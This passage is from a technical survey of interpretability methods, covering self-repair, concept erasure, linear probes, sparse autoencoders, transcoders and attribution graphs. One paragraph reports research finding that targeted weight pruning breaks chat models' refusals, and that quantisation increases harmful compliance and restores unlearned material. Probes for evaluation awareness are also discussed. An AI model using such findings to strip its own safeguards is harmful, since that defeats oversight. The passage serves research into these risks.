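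*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a different possibility, a backup that does nothing until the main component fails. Suppose the main component outputs $a = 1$ and the backup outputs $\text{ReLU}(1 - 2a)$. The backup outputs 0 while the main component works and 1 when that component is removed ($a = 0$), so the total is 1 either way. Deleting the backup from the intact model or slightly changing its input has no effect. No test that examines such a backup only in the intact model can distinguish it from an irrelevant component.

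GPT-2 small has backup attention heads for completing "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three main heads help write "Mary". Removing all three lowers the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three together with those eight does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Gong and colleagues find backups by measuring how much each head's importance grows once the main heads are removed. This ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Their method requires knowing the main heads beforehand.

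The backup account predicts a threshold response, while the released-brake account of Ahmad and colleagues predicts a straight line. In the same GPT-2 circuit, they found that seven of the ten heads they could test followed a straight line, all with negative slopes. This favours their account for those seven heads, but real backups remain possible in the other three and in one other task. A backup can supply the missing answer, while a released brake only makes the remaining evidence count for more. Recovery after ablation is therefore weak evidence that the network stored the information twice.

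Self-repair may also weaken as models grow. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) did comparable damage to the heads that retrieve names in six Pythia models. When the damage removed 0.5 logits, the 410-million-parameter model recovered all of it, while the 12-billion-parameter model still lost 0.38. Much of the difference came from heads that suppress the answer in the intact model. These heads had much less effect in the larger model, so there was less suppression to release. Preventing some of the larger model's heads from adjusting increased the damage by about 0.30 logits, which shows that it still had useful backups.

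### What pruning and quantisation remove first

Redundancy allows developers to shrink models. Pruning sets weights to zero or removes whole components, and quantisation stores weights with fewer bits, so a 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values. Overall scores often change little, but an average doesn't show which inputs the model handles worse. If one kind of case makes up 0.1% of a test, failing every such case lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

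Rare cases seem to suffer first when networks are compressed or lose neurons. Hooker and colleagues found in 2019 that compressing image classifiers disproportionately reduced their accuracy on rare examples. Vedant Nanda and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they dropped neurons, with a few classes accounting for most of the lost accuracy. For language models, Gupta and colleagues cite separate studies that found losses in factual knowledge, long texts and less common languages. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Duan, who used a fixed sparse autoencoder to compare Gemma-2-2B before and after 7-bit quantisation. The quantised model was slightly better at predicting text, but 18.7% of the autoencoder's active features had degraded.

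Self-repair can also hide damage from compression. When Gupta and colleagues applied deliberately crude quantisation to ten retrieval heads in the smallest Pythia model, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54. With a better quantisation method, the share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest, although not steadily. A developer who tests compression on a small model could therefore underestimate the damage to a large one. The experiments cover one simple task and only some of each model's weights, so they don't show how large this damage is in practice.

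Compression can weaken safety behaviour. Wei and colleagues reported in 2024 that removing about 3% of the weights in aligned chat models, chosen for their importance to safety but not to general ability, broke the models' refusals. That was a targeted attack, but Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that ordinary quantisation methods also made chat models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

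Quantisation can undo earlier training. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues studied models trained to forget particular material. With methods that also tried to preserve general ability, the models retained an average of 21% of the material at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantisation. This is probably because such training changes the weights only slightly. For example, if it changes a weight from 0.31 to 0.33 and quantisation rounds to the nearest 0.1, both values become 0.3. A quantised model may therefore behave differently from the full-precision model that was tested.

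### Erasing a concept on purpose

Concept erasure tries to remove one property from a set of activation vectors and leave the rest unchanged. Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection in 2020. The method trains a linear classifier to predict the property, removes the component of every vector along the classifier's direction, and repeats until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

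Redundant copies are one reason that removing a concept can take more than one round. Suppose two neurons hold the same concept, $z = \pm 1$, with noise of standard deviation 1 in the first and 2 in the second. The best linear classifier gives the cleaner copy four times the weight of the other and is right 87% of the time. Removing its direction, $(1, 0.25)$, still lets another classifier identify the concept about 65% of the time. A second round removes the concept, but it also removes everything else those two neurons held.

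LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this by removing the difference between the average vectors for the two values of the concept. If that difference is $\delta$, the overall average is $\mu$ and the covariance matrix of the vectors is $\Sigma$, the erased vector is

$$h' = h - \delta\,\frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}.$$

After LEACE is applied, both groups of vectors have the same average. Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear classifier can then do better than a constant guess on any of the usual convex training losses. Among linear maps with an added constant that do this, LEACE changes the vectors the least on average. In the two-neuron example, it removes one dimension and keeps the difference between the copies, in which the concept cancels out.

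Information about a concept can remain even when the averages are equal. Suppose three neurons hold $z$, $s$ and $zs$, where $s$ is a random sign independent of the concept. LEACE sets the first neuron to zero and leaves the other two alone, because neither is correlated with $z$. But the product of those two is $z$. The four-neuron ReLU readout that computed AND earlier returns this product when its inputs are $s$ and $zs$, so the next layer could recover the concept.

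The guarantee also applies only to the activations used to compute the averages, so the two groups' averages may differ again on other text. If the experimenter erases the concept at one token, a later attention layer may copy it back from another token. Belrose and colleagues erased the concept at every layer in turn. This removes any copy that becomes linearly readable again at the next layer, but a nonlinear copy can still influence the computation within each layer.

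## What does a probe show about a property named in advance?

If a probe scores well on new data, the property is readable from the layer being probed, at least in data of that kind. The score alone doesn't show that the probe reads the intended property, or that the network uses it. Researchers use controls to check what the probe reads, and interventions to check whether the network uses the property.

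### Building a probe

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model represents a statement as true. The evaluator first runs the model on labelled true and false statements and records its activation vectors. The two classes should be about the same size, because if 95% of the statements are true, a probe that always outputs "true" is right 95% of the time.

The evaluator must also choose a layer and a token. One option is to train a probe at each layer and token and keep the best. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) instead intervened on the model. It used two prompts that differed in one word, so that the final statement was true in one and false in the other, and copied vectors one at a time from the true run into the false one. In LLaMA-2-13B, copying vectors at the end of the statement and at its full stop shifted the answer towards "TRUE", so the probes read the vector at the full stop.

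The most common probe is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

$$P(\text{true} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v \cdot h + b)}}.$$

Training chooses the probe direction $v$ and the bias $b$ to give the correct labels high probability, usually with a penalty on large weights. The main alternative needs no training. It takes the average vector of each class, $\mu_1$ for true and $\mu_0$ for false, and uses their difference:

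$$v = \mu_1 - \mu_0, \qquad \text{answer "true" if } v \cdot h > v \cdot \frac{\mu_1 + \mu_0}{2}.$$

This threshold lies halfway between the average scores of the two classes. An evaluator who needs fewer false alarms can raise it.

The last step is to test the probe on examples that were not used to fit it or choose the layer. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), for example, used 5,000 examples of each class and held back 20%. Many papers report AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. It doesn't depend on a classification threshold, and random guessing gives 0.5.

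### When the two methods disagree

Let truth be $z = \pm 1$ along the direction $(1, 0)$, and let an unrelated feature $f$, normally distributed with standard deviation 2, lie along $(0.6, 0.8)$. The difference of means points along $(1, 0)$, the direction of truth, but its reading is $z + 0.6f$, so it is right only about 80% of the time. Logistic regression finds $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is perpendicular to the direction of $f$, so its reading is $0.8z$ and is always right.

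Logistic regression is therefore the better detector here, and the difference of means is the better steering direction. Moving the activation vector one unit along $(0.8, -0.6)$ raises $z$ by 1.25 but also lowers $f$ by 0.75. The direction $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the vectors within each class, corrects the difference of means for this interference. *The Geometry of Truth* proves that logistic regression finds this direction when data is unlimited and both classes have the same covariance.

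The difference of means gives the wrong direction when the other feature is correlated with the labels. If $f$ averages 1 higher in true statements than in false ones, the difference becomes $(2.6, 0.8)$, a mixture of both features.

*The Geometry of Truth* compared difference of means with logistic regression by adding the direction from each method to the model's activations. An effect of 1 means that the model labels false statements as true with the same confidence as it labels true statements. The directions were computed from statements about cities and tested on Spanish vocabulary. In LLaMA-2-13B, difference of means had an effect of 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13, although their accuracies were similar. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the effects were 0.58 and 0.55, so the advantage of difference of means may not hold for larger models.

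The choice of method can also matter when the style of the text changes. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on textbook prose about medicine. On clinical notes written in shorthand, the difference of means had an AUROC 0.07 higher than the other method, on average across four models. The two methods did about equally well on the other styles.

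### Controls on the score

A flexible probe can memorise its training labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by assigning each word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. They trained probes on ELMo's representations to predict either the real parts of speech or the random ones. ELMo is an early language model.

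| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Difference ("selectivity") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The second probe could have achieved nearly all of its score by recognising words and memorising a label for each. Low accuracy on random labels makes that explanation unlikely. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the activations came from a random model, so this control depends on how easily words can be identified from the activations, as well as on the probe.

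Random control labels should preserve any shortcut the experimenter suspects a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to separate successful from failed states in two language models. Because success rates differed by position, a probe could have scored well just by inferring the position. Shuffling the labels only among states at the same position gave the control probes the same shortcut, and all 50 real probes still beat their controls, by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC.

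Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how hard a property is to learn. Imagine sending the labels to someone who already has the activations. The first $t_1$ labels, each with $K$ possible values, go without any help. After each block, both sides train the same probe on all the labels sent so far, and its probabilities determine the cost of the next block:

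$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i} \log_2 p_i(\text{labels in block } i+1).$$

A label to which the probe gives probability 0.9 takes 0.15 bits to encode, while one at 0.5 takes a full bit. A property that the probe learns from few examples therefore has a short code. On ELMo's embedding layer, a probe scored 96.3% on random labels and 93.7% on real parts of speech, but the random labels took 302 kilobits to encode and the real ones 173. Description length therefore reveals when a score depends on extensive memorisation, but not when it depends on an easy shortcut, which would also have a short code.

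Another control replaces the trained network with an untrained one. When Voita and Titov randomised all of ELMo's weights above the embedding layer, the probe's accuracy on parts of speech fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%. A probe on the embeddings alone reached 91.3%. As explained earlier, random mixing makes many combinations of inputs readable, so only the gap between the trained and untrained networks is evidence that training these layers made the property easier to read.

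None of these controls catches a surface cue that tracks the labels. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined a dataset that several studies use to score probes for evaluation awareness. Its "testing" examples are multiple-choice questions and its "deployment" examples are real user requests. A classifier given only which words appeared in each prompt, such as "choices", had an AUROC of 0.993. A probe could match that without detecting anything about evaluation. If a probe doesn't beat such a baseline, the test can't show whether it detects more than surface cues. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), by contrast, a probe scored 0.97, 17 points above a classifier that used only surface features.

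Choosing the best of many layers also inflates scores. Noël recomputed a published set of directions after randomly swapping which prompt in each pair counted as positive, which removes the directions' meaning. The new directions still reached 70–116% of the published scores, measured as the largest distance from an AUROC of 0.5 at any layer.

Testing a probe on a different kind of data can expose its reliance on cues specific to the training set. One probe in *The Geometry of Truth* was trained to detect probable text, without truth labels. It accurately separated true from false statements about Spanish vocabulary, where probability and truth correlated at 0.95. It did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tended to be less probable. An evaluator who tested it only on Spanish vocabulary might have mistaken it for a truth probe. Varied tests still can't expose a cue that accompanies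 the property in every test set.

### What low and high scores leave open

A low score may mean that the probe was the wrong kind, had too little data or was applied in the wrong place. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when a property is absent and $+1$ or $-1$, equally often, when it is present. Its average output is 0 in both cases, so the difference of means is 0. Its AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance. Yet the square of its output is always 1 when the property is present and 0 when it is absent. A low score therefore rules out only representations that this probe could have found with this data.

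A high score can come from a direction that the network ignores. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found an extreme case in Llama-2-7B with probes that predicted people's birth years from their names. To test a direction $v$ (scaled to length 1), they used an interchange intervention. They ran the model on one person's name and replaced the activation's component along $v$ with its value for another person:

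$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \left(v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}}\right) v.$$

If the model uses $v$ for birth years, its prediction should move towards the second person's decade.

| Direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error after the interchange |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Least squares with a penalty on large weights | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Direction trained on the interchange itself | 0.69 | 6.4 |

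The first column gives errors as fractions of the variance in birth years, and the second gives them in squared decades. The most accurate probe did no better on the interchange than leaving the model unchanged. The last row uses distributed alignment search, which adjusts the direction by gradient descent until the interchange has the intended effect.

Emneby and colleagues explain the failure by looking at the probe's weight on each principal component of the activations, which is

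$$\frac{\text{covariance with the target}}{\text{variance of the component} + \lambda/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. With 8,000 examples and a target of variance 1, an irrelevant component with standard deviation 0.01 has a chance covariance of about 0.0001. Without a penalty, its weight is about 1.1. A useful component with variance 1 and covariance 0.5 gets a weight of only 0.5. With their penalty of $\lambda = 10{,}000$, the weights become about 0.0001 and 0.22.

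The Llama probes were fitted and scored on the same 8,000 prompts. With 4,096 weights, a probe would explain about half the variance of a random target, so the error of 0.07 is lower than it would be on new prompts. The same pattern appeared in a toy transformer, where the data covered every possible short input, so sampling noise isn't the whole explanation.

### Testing use by deletion

Experimenters also delete a probe's direction and check whether the model gets worse. As with the redundant neurons described earlier, a small drop in performance may only mean that another copy of the information remains. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, recommends training a new probe after the deletion. In small transformers and recurrent networks that tracked a running state, such as whether the number of ones so far was odd, new probes almost always recovered the original accuracy.

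A stronger test is to remove directions with iterative nullspace projection, described earlier, and run the model without them. On two of the tasks, these networks lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy when one direction was deleted. After repeated deletion, they lost 78–98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten cases, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 4%. Repeated deletion often removed about 100 of the layer's 128 dimensions, and in many cases a new probe still did better than chance.

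In one network, the new probe's accuracy fell to chance, but the model still solved the task. The information must have survived in a nonlinear form or reached the output by another route. Jiang also found that, in the pretrained models tested, the layer where a probe was most accurate was never the layer where deleting its direction did the most damage. In Pythia-160M, a probe for bracket depth was most accurate at layer 11, but deleting its direction did the most damage at layer 7.

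An intervention can also make a model appear to use a feature that it ordinarily doesn't. Jiang cites a 2024 finding by Makelov and colleagues that changing a direction can alter the output through a normally dormant pathway.

### A dictionary built from class means

If researchers already know which properties matter for a task, they can use class means to describe the whole activation vector. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) did this in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* for the GPT-2 small task mentioned earlier, in which John gives a drink to Mary. Other researchers had identified three relevant properties: the name to predict (Mary), the repeated name (John), and which of them comes first.

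For each value of each property, they averaged the activations of all prompts with that value and subtracted the overall average $\bar h$:

$$u_{\text{answer}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{answer} = \text{Mary}] - \bar h.$$

The reconstruction $\hat h$ is $\bar h$ plus three such vectors, one per property. Averages work here because the three properties vary independently in the prompts. If they didn't, the vector for one property would include part of another, and in that case the paper recommends fitting all the vectors together by least squares.

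They tested the dictionary at several groups of attention heads, measuring how strongly the model preferred the right name to the repeated one. The model normally prefers the right name by about 3.3 logits.

- **Sufficiency.** They replaced $h$ with $\hat h$ and measured how much of the preference remained. If it were 3.0, the score would be $3.0/3.3 \approx 0.91$.
- **Necessity.** They kept only what the dictionary misses, replacing $h$ with $\bar h + (h - \hat h)$, and compared the damage with that from using $\bar h$ alone. If the average alone left a preference of 0.3 and the leftover part raised it to 0.6, the score would be $1 - 0.3/3.0 = 0.9$.
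- **Control.** To change the answer from Mary to Anna, they subtracted Mary's vector and added Anna's. They then checked whether the model predicted the same word as when they inserted activations from a real prompt about Anna.

The dictionary did well on all three. In an earlier version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) report that the edits matched the real replacement more than 80% of the time. For the repeated name, this is weak evidence because making no edit often gave the same prediction.

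These tests support much stronger claims than a probe's accuracy does, but they depended on short, formulaic prompts and an existing account of how the model solves the task. Makelov and colleagues call their own choice of properties a central limitation. The dictionary also can't describe a property that nobody supplied.

### Labels that track the property

Every method in this section needs someone to name the property and label examples of it. If a correlate agrees with the property in 95% of the examples, a probe that reads only the correlate scores 95%, and held-out examples from the same source won't reveal the problem. The same probe would score 50% on a dataset with equal numbers of all four combinations of property and correlate. Such a dataset can only be built for correlates that someone has thought of and can vary independently of the property. *The Geometry of Truth* used simple,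 uncontroversial statements, so its probes may detect whether a statement is commonly believed instead of whether it is true.

Matched pairs of prompts help isolate a property, because subtracting one activation from the other cancels whatever the two prompts share. Any other systematic difference remains. Noël wrote six phrasings that announce an evaluation and six that suggest ordinary use, then put all 36 combinations around identical task text. Directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while those from different wordings averaged only 0.37.

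The wording also changed whether a researcher would conclude that evaluation awareness rises or falls with model size. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between size and the evaluation-awareness score ranged from $-0.99$ to $+0.94$, depending on the pair of wordings. Four models is a small sample, but two other model families also gave both positive and negative correlations.

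## How do sparse decompositions find features that nobody named?

Unlike probes, sparse decompositions start from unlabelled data. They split a network's activations, computations or weights into many candidate parts, only a few of which are active on any one input. People or other language models then work out what each part responds to.

### One activation through a sparse autoencoder

In symbols, a sparse autoencoder's encoder computes latent values $z$ from an activation vector $h$, and its dictionary of directions $D$ turns them back into a vector:

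$$z = \text{ReLU}(Eh + b), \qquad \hat h = Dz + c.$$

Each column of $D$ is one latent's direction, scaled to length 1. There are usually many more latents than entries in $h$, to allow for superposition. Training adjusts $E$, $D$ and the biases $b$ and $c$ on a large sample of activation vectors to make this loss small:

$$L = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is the sparsity penalty, whose strength $\lambda$ the experimenter chooses. The dictionary directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty without making the latent values sparser, by shrinking them all and lengthening the directions to match.

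Suppose the layer has width 2 and there are three latents, whose directions match three true features. The encoder uses the same directions as the dictionary, every entry of $b$ is $-0.6$, and $c$ is zero. Only the first feature is active, with value 2, so $h = (2, 0)$.

| Latent | Direction | Projection of $h$ | With bias | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
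| 3 | (−0.8, 0.6) | −1.6 | −2.2 | 0 |

The reconstruction is $1.4\,(1, 0) + 0.6\,(0.6, 0.8) = (1.76, 0.48)$, with a squared error of $0.24^2 + 0.48^2 \approx 0.29$. The latent values add up to 2, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.2 and the loss is about 0.49.

Even though the dictionary is perfect, latent 1 has the value 1.4 instead of 2, and latent 2 is active when its feature is absent. Lowering latent 2's bias to $-1.2$ would make it inactive here, but its value would then be only 0.8 when its feature had the value 2.

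Basis pursuit would find the right values here, but Shi and colleagues cite an argument that the encoder should be simple, because the network's own neurons might not be able to use features that only a complex solver can extract. The argument's proponents did not test it.

### Repairs to the encoder

The sparsity penalty makes latent values too small even when no other feature interferes, an effect called shrinkage. If one latent with value $z$ represents a feature of value 1, training minimises $(1 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the latent's value is 0.5 instead of 1.

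An encoder determines which latents are active and estimates their values, but only the first task needs a sparsity penalty. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates the two. In its Gated autoencoder, a gate switches each latent on or off, a second path sets its value, and the penalty applies only to the gate. Both paths use the same directions with different scales and biases, so the second path adds few parameters.

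This removed the shrinkage. At many of the places tested in models of up to 7 billion parameters, the Gated version needed about half as many active latents for the same accuracy, though training it took up to 1.5 times as much compute. Correcting an ordinary autoencoder's values without changing its directions gave only a small part of the improvement, so most of it came from learning better directions. Raters judged 342 latents without knowing which design each came from, and the results did not establish that the Gated ones were easier to interpret.

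Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed the penalty. Their TopK encoder keeps the $k$ largest latent values and sets the rest to zero. In the worked example, with no biases and $k = 1$, it keeps the 2 and discards the 1.2, so the reconstruction is exact. The experimenter can also choose the number of active latents directly, without searching for a $\lambda$ that produces it.

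Another problem with large autoencoders is that many latents stop activating and then get no gradient to bring them back. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died. To prevent this, they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the dictionary and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct whatever the live ones miss. In an autoencoder with 16 million latents, trained on activations from GPT-4, only 7% were dead.

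When Gao and colleagues substituted that autoencoder's reconstructions for GPT-4's activations, the loss was what GPT-4's training recipe would reach with 10% of the compute. The loss rose by only 1.8% as much as it did when they set the activations to zero, but this comparison is less informative, because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any substitute would score well by comparison.

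TopK makes each latent's activity depend on how strong the others are. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each latent its own threshold. Its JumpReLU function leaves values above the threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. With no biases and thresholds of 1.5, the worked example again gives 2, 0 and 0, and latent 2 still returns 2 when its own feature has a value of 2.

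JumpReLU training penalises the number of active latents instead of the sum of their values, which avoids shrinkage but makes the thresholds hard to train. For any one input, a tiny change in a threshold almost never changes the loss, so the gradient is zero. But across many inputs, raising a threshold turns the latent off on the few inputs where its value was just above it, which changes the average loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this average effect from inputs near the threshold, comparing the $\lambda$ reduction in the penalty each time the latent turns off with the change in reconstruction error. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed activations more accurately than the Gated design at the same sparsity, and at least as accurately as TopK. Gemma Scope, an open collection of more than 400 autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU.

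A fixed number of latents per token is also wasteful, since some tokens need more than others. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a version that selects the largest values across a whole batch. With $k = 20$ and 1,000 tokens in the batch, it keeps the 20,000 largest, so one token might use 5 latents and another 60. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection so that a token's latents don't depend on the other tokens in its batch. BatchTopK is still in use, for example throughout *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Matryoshka autoencoders add nested dictionaries to BatchTopK, which makes specialised latents less likely to take over cases that a general latent should cover.

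All these designs aim to reconstruct activations accurately with few active latents, but that goal can mislead when taken to an extreme. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited latents could give every activation vector its own latent. It would then reconstruct every vector perfectly with $k = 1$ but reveal nothing about the network.

### Training on behaviour

Squared error gives the most weight to the directions along which activations vary most, but the network may make little use of them. Suppose activations have variance 100 along one direction, which later layers ignore, and variance 1 along another, which determines the model's answer. Leaving 2% of the first direction's variance unexplained adds 2 to the average error, while losing the second direction entirely adds only 1. An autoencoder with too few latents to avoid both losses would therefore have a lower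 error if it dropped the second direction.

End-to-end training, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces this target. It feeds the reconstruction to the network's later layers and uses the KL divergence to measure how much the resulting predicted probabilities differ from the original ones. At the same sparsity, autoencoders trained this way raised the model's loss by less than 45% of the amount that ordinary ones did.

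Shi and colleagues describe a case from that work in which an ordinary autoencoder placed 593 latents in a cluster around one high-variance direction. Replacing the activations along that direction with values from other inputs barely changed the output, except at the first token. An end-to-end version that also had to match the activations in later layers placed two latents there. Matching later layers matters because training on the output alone gave different latents from different random starts, and the later layers reached their predictions by different routes.

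### Putting names to latents

Latents come without labels, so researchers usually collect texts that activate a latent and look for what the texts have in common, or ask a language model to do so. Natural language autoencoders go further and rebuild the activation vector from a written description.

A description of a latent can be too broad and still seem accurate. Gao and colleagues cite a latent that activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" scored well because it fit every text that activated the latent, but most uses of the word did not activate it. Testing a description properly requires texts that fit it but might not activate the latent, and more of them as latents become rarer and more specific.

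### From activations to computation

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network, but it doesn't show how the features there produce features in later layers. The MLP layers in between make this hard to trace because a feature typically affects many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. The feature's effect therefore depends on what else is active.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda addressed this in 2024 with transcoders. A transcoder has the same parts as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the vector that enters an MLP layer and predicts the vector that leaves it. It therefore imitates the layer with a larger number of units that are rarely active.

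This makes connections between latents easy to calculate. Suppose an earlier latent has value $z_i$ and direction $D_i$, and a later latent reads along the direction $e_j$. The direct contribution of the first to the second, before the second's threshold, is

$$z_i\,(D_i \cdot e_j).$$

If the dot product is 0.4, a value of 3 contributes 1.2 and a value of 1 contributes 0.4. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input. With ordinary autoencoders, the path runs through the MLP layer's own neurons, so the strength of the connection varies with the input.

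The 0.4 describes the transcoder, and it applies to the network only as far as the transcoder imitates the network accurately. Studies disagree about how well transcoders do this compared with autoencoders. Dunefsky and colleagues found them at least as good on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, while the Gemma Scope team found them worse at all six layers it compared in Gemma 2 2B. Both teams acknowledge that they may have tuned their own preferred method more carefully.

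### Dictionaries that span layers

The residual stream carries a feature from layer to layer, so autoencoders trained on different layers may each learn the same direction. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in 2024 to avoid this repetition. In the basic version, each latent reads from and writes to every layer the crosscoder covers. In other versions, each latent reads at one layer and writes only to that layer and later ones, which follows the order of the network's computation.

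On an 18-layer model, the basic version achieved a lower loss than separate autoencoders with the same total number of latents. With large training budgets, however, it needed about twice the compute to reach the same loss. The directions of some latents drifted gradually from layer to layer. Shi and colleagues note two possible explanations: several layers build the feature together, or one layer forms it and later ones amplify it.

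A cross-layer transcoder applies the same idea to computation. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer $\ell$ is therefore a sum over all the layers up to that point:

$$\hat y_\ell = \sum_{\ell' \leq \ell} D_{\ell' \to \ell}\, z_{\ell'}.$$

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced all the MLP layers in the smaller model with its largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of the test prompts. The test was fairly demanding, because they chose prompts that the model got right with less than 80% confidence.

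### Attribution graphs

Agreement on half the prompts is too low for explaining individual outputs, so Ameisen and colleagues correct the imitation for each prompt they study. As Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains, this "local replacement model" adds the reconstruction error back to the transcoder's predictions, which restores the original MLP outputs. It also holds the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values in the real model. The corrected model gives exactly the original output, and each latent's value before its threshold is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model.

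An attribution graph displays these contributions. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the errors and the possible outputs, and each edge shows how much one node contributes to another. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and lowers the explained share of behaviour by 20%.

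Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the start of an invented acronym, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to latents that promote that word's first letter in the right position. Those paths meet at latents that promote "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that it acts mainly by changing where the model attends, which the method cannot explain because it holds attention fixed.

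The errors that make the outputs match can also be used to measure how much the graph leaves unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues scale the sizes of the edges entering each node so that they add up to 1, then multiply them along each path to the output. The replacement score is the share of influence that runs from the prompt through latents rather than starting at an error. It was 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder, so the other 39% started at error nodes. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph can't show where that influence came from.

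Per-layer transcoders with the same total number of latents scored only 0.37. But the two types were almost equal on completeness, at 0.80 for cross-layer and 0.78 for per-layer transcoders. Completeness is the average share of a node's input that comes from latents or tokens rather than errors, with influential nodes weighted more heavily.

Path length can explain most of this difference. The average path was 2.3 steps long in a cross-layer graph and 3.7 in a per-layer one. If every step keeps the share given by the completeness score, the shares that survive are roughly

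$$0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40,$$

which are close to the two replacement scores. Cross-layer transcoders therefore seem to gain mainly by having fewer steps, with about the same loss at each one.

A graph with fewer steps is easier to read but can misrepresent the computation. On a prompt about capitals, the per-layer graph had a path through seven Copenhagen latents in a row, which the cross-layer graph collapsed into latents at the first layer. The per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph did not show. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the simpler graph is unfaithful to the real network if the network works as the per-layer graph shows.

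The error terms guarantee that the local model's output matches the real model's, so the match is not evidence about the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a source of hypotheses to test on the real model. When they ablated latents in the real model, the sizes of the effects on later latents had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's predictions. They also made the same changes in both models. The effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

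### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights, rather than its activations, into parts. One reason to do this is that a transcoder computes in a different form from the network it approximates, so it is hard to turn a finding about the transcoder into a precise edit of the network. Superposition also makes it harder to read the connection between two features from the weights, because overlapping features contribute to the same number.

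Braun and colleagues proposed the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). It looks for a set of simple components that add up to the trained weights, where most components are unnecessary for any given input. It recovered the known mechanisms of toy models, including some that used superposition. However, each component has as many numbers as the network has weights, so storing a thousand components takes a thousand times as much memory as storing the network itself.

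Later in 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues reduced this cost with stochastic parameter decomposition, which splits each weight matrix into "subcomponents". A subcomponent reads the activation along one direction $v$ and writes the result along another direction $u$:

$$\text{output} = u\,(v \cdot h).$$

With $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $u = (2, 0)$, the input $(2, 0)$ gives the output $(2.4, 0)$, while the input $(-0.8, 0.6)$ gives zero. Deleting this subcomponent would therefore not change the output for the second input. For each token, a separate network estimates every subcomponent's importance on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then weakens the less important ones by random amounts and penalises any change in the output.

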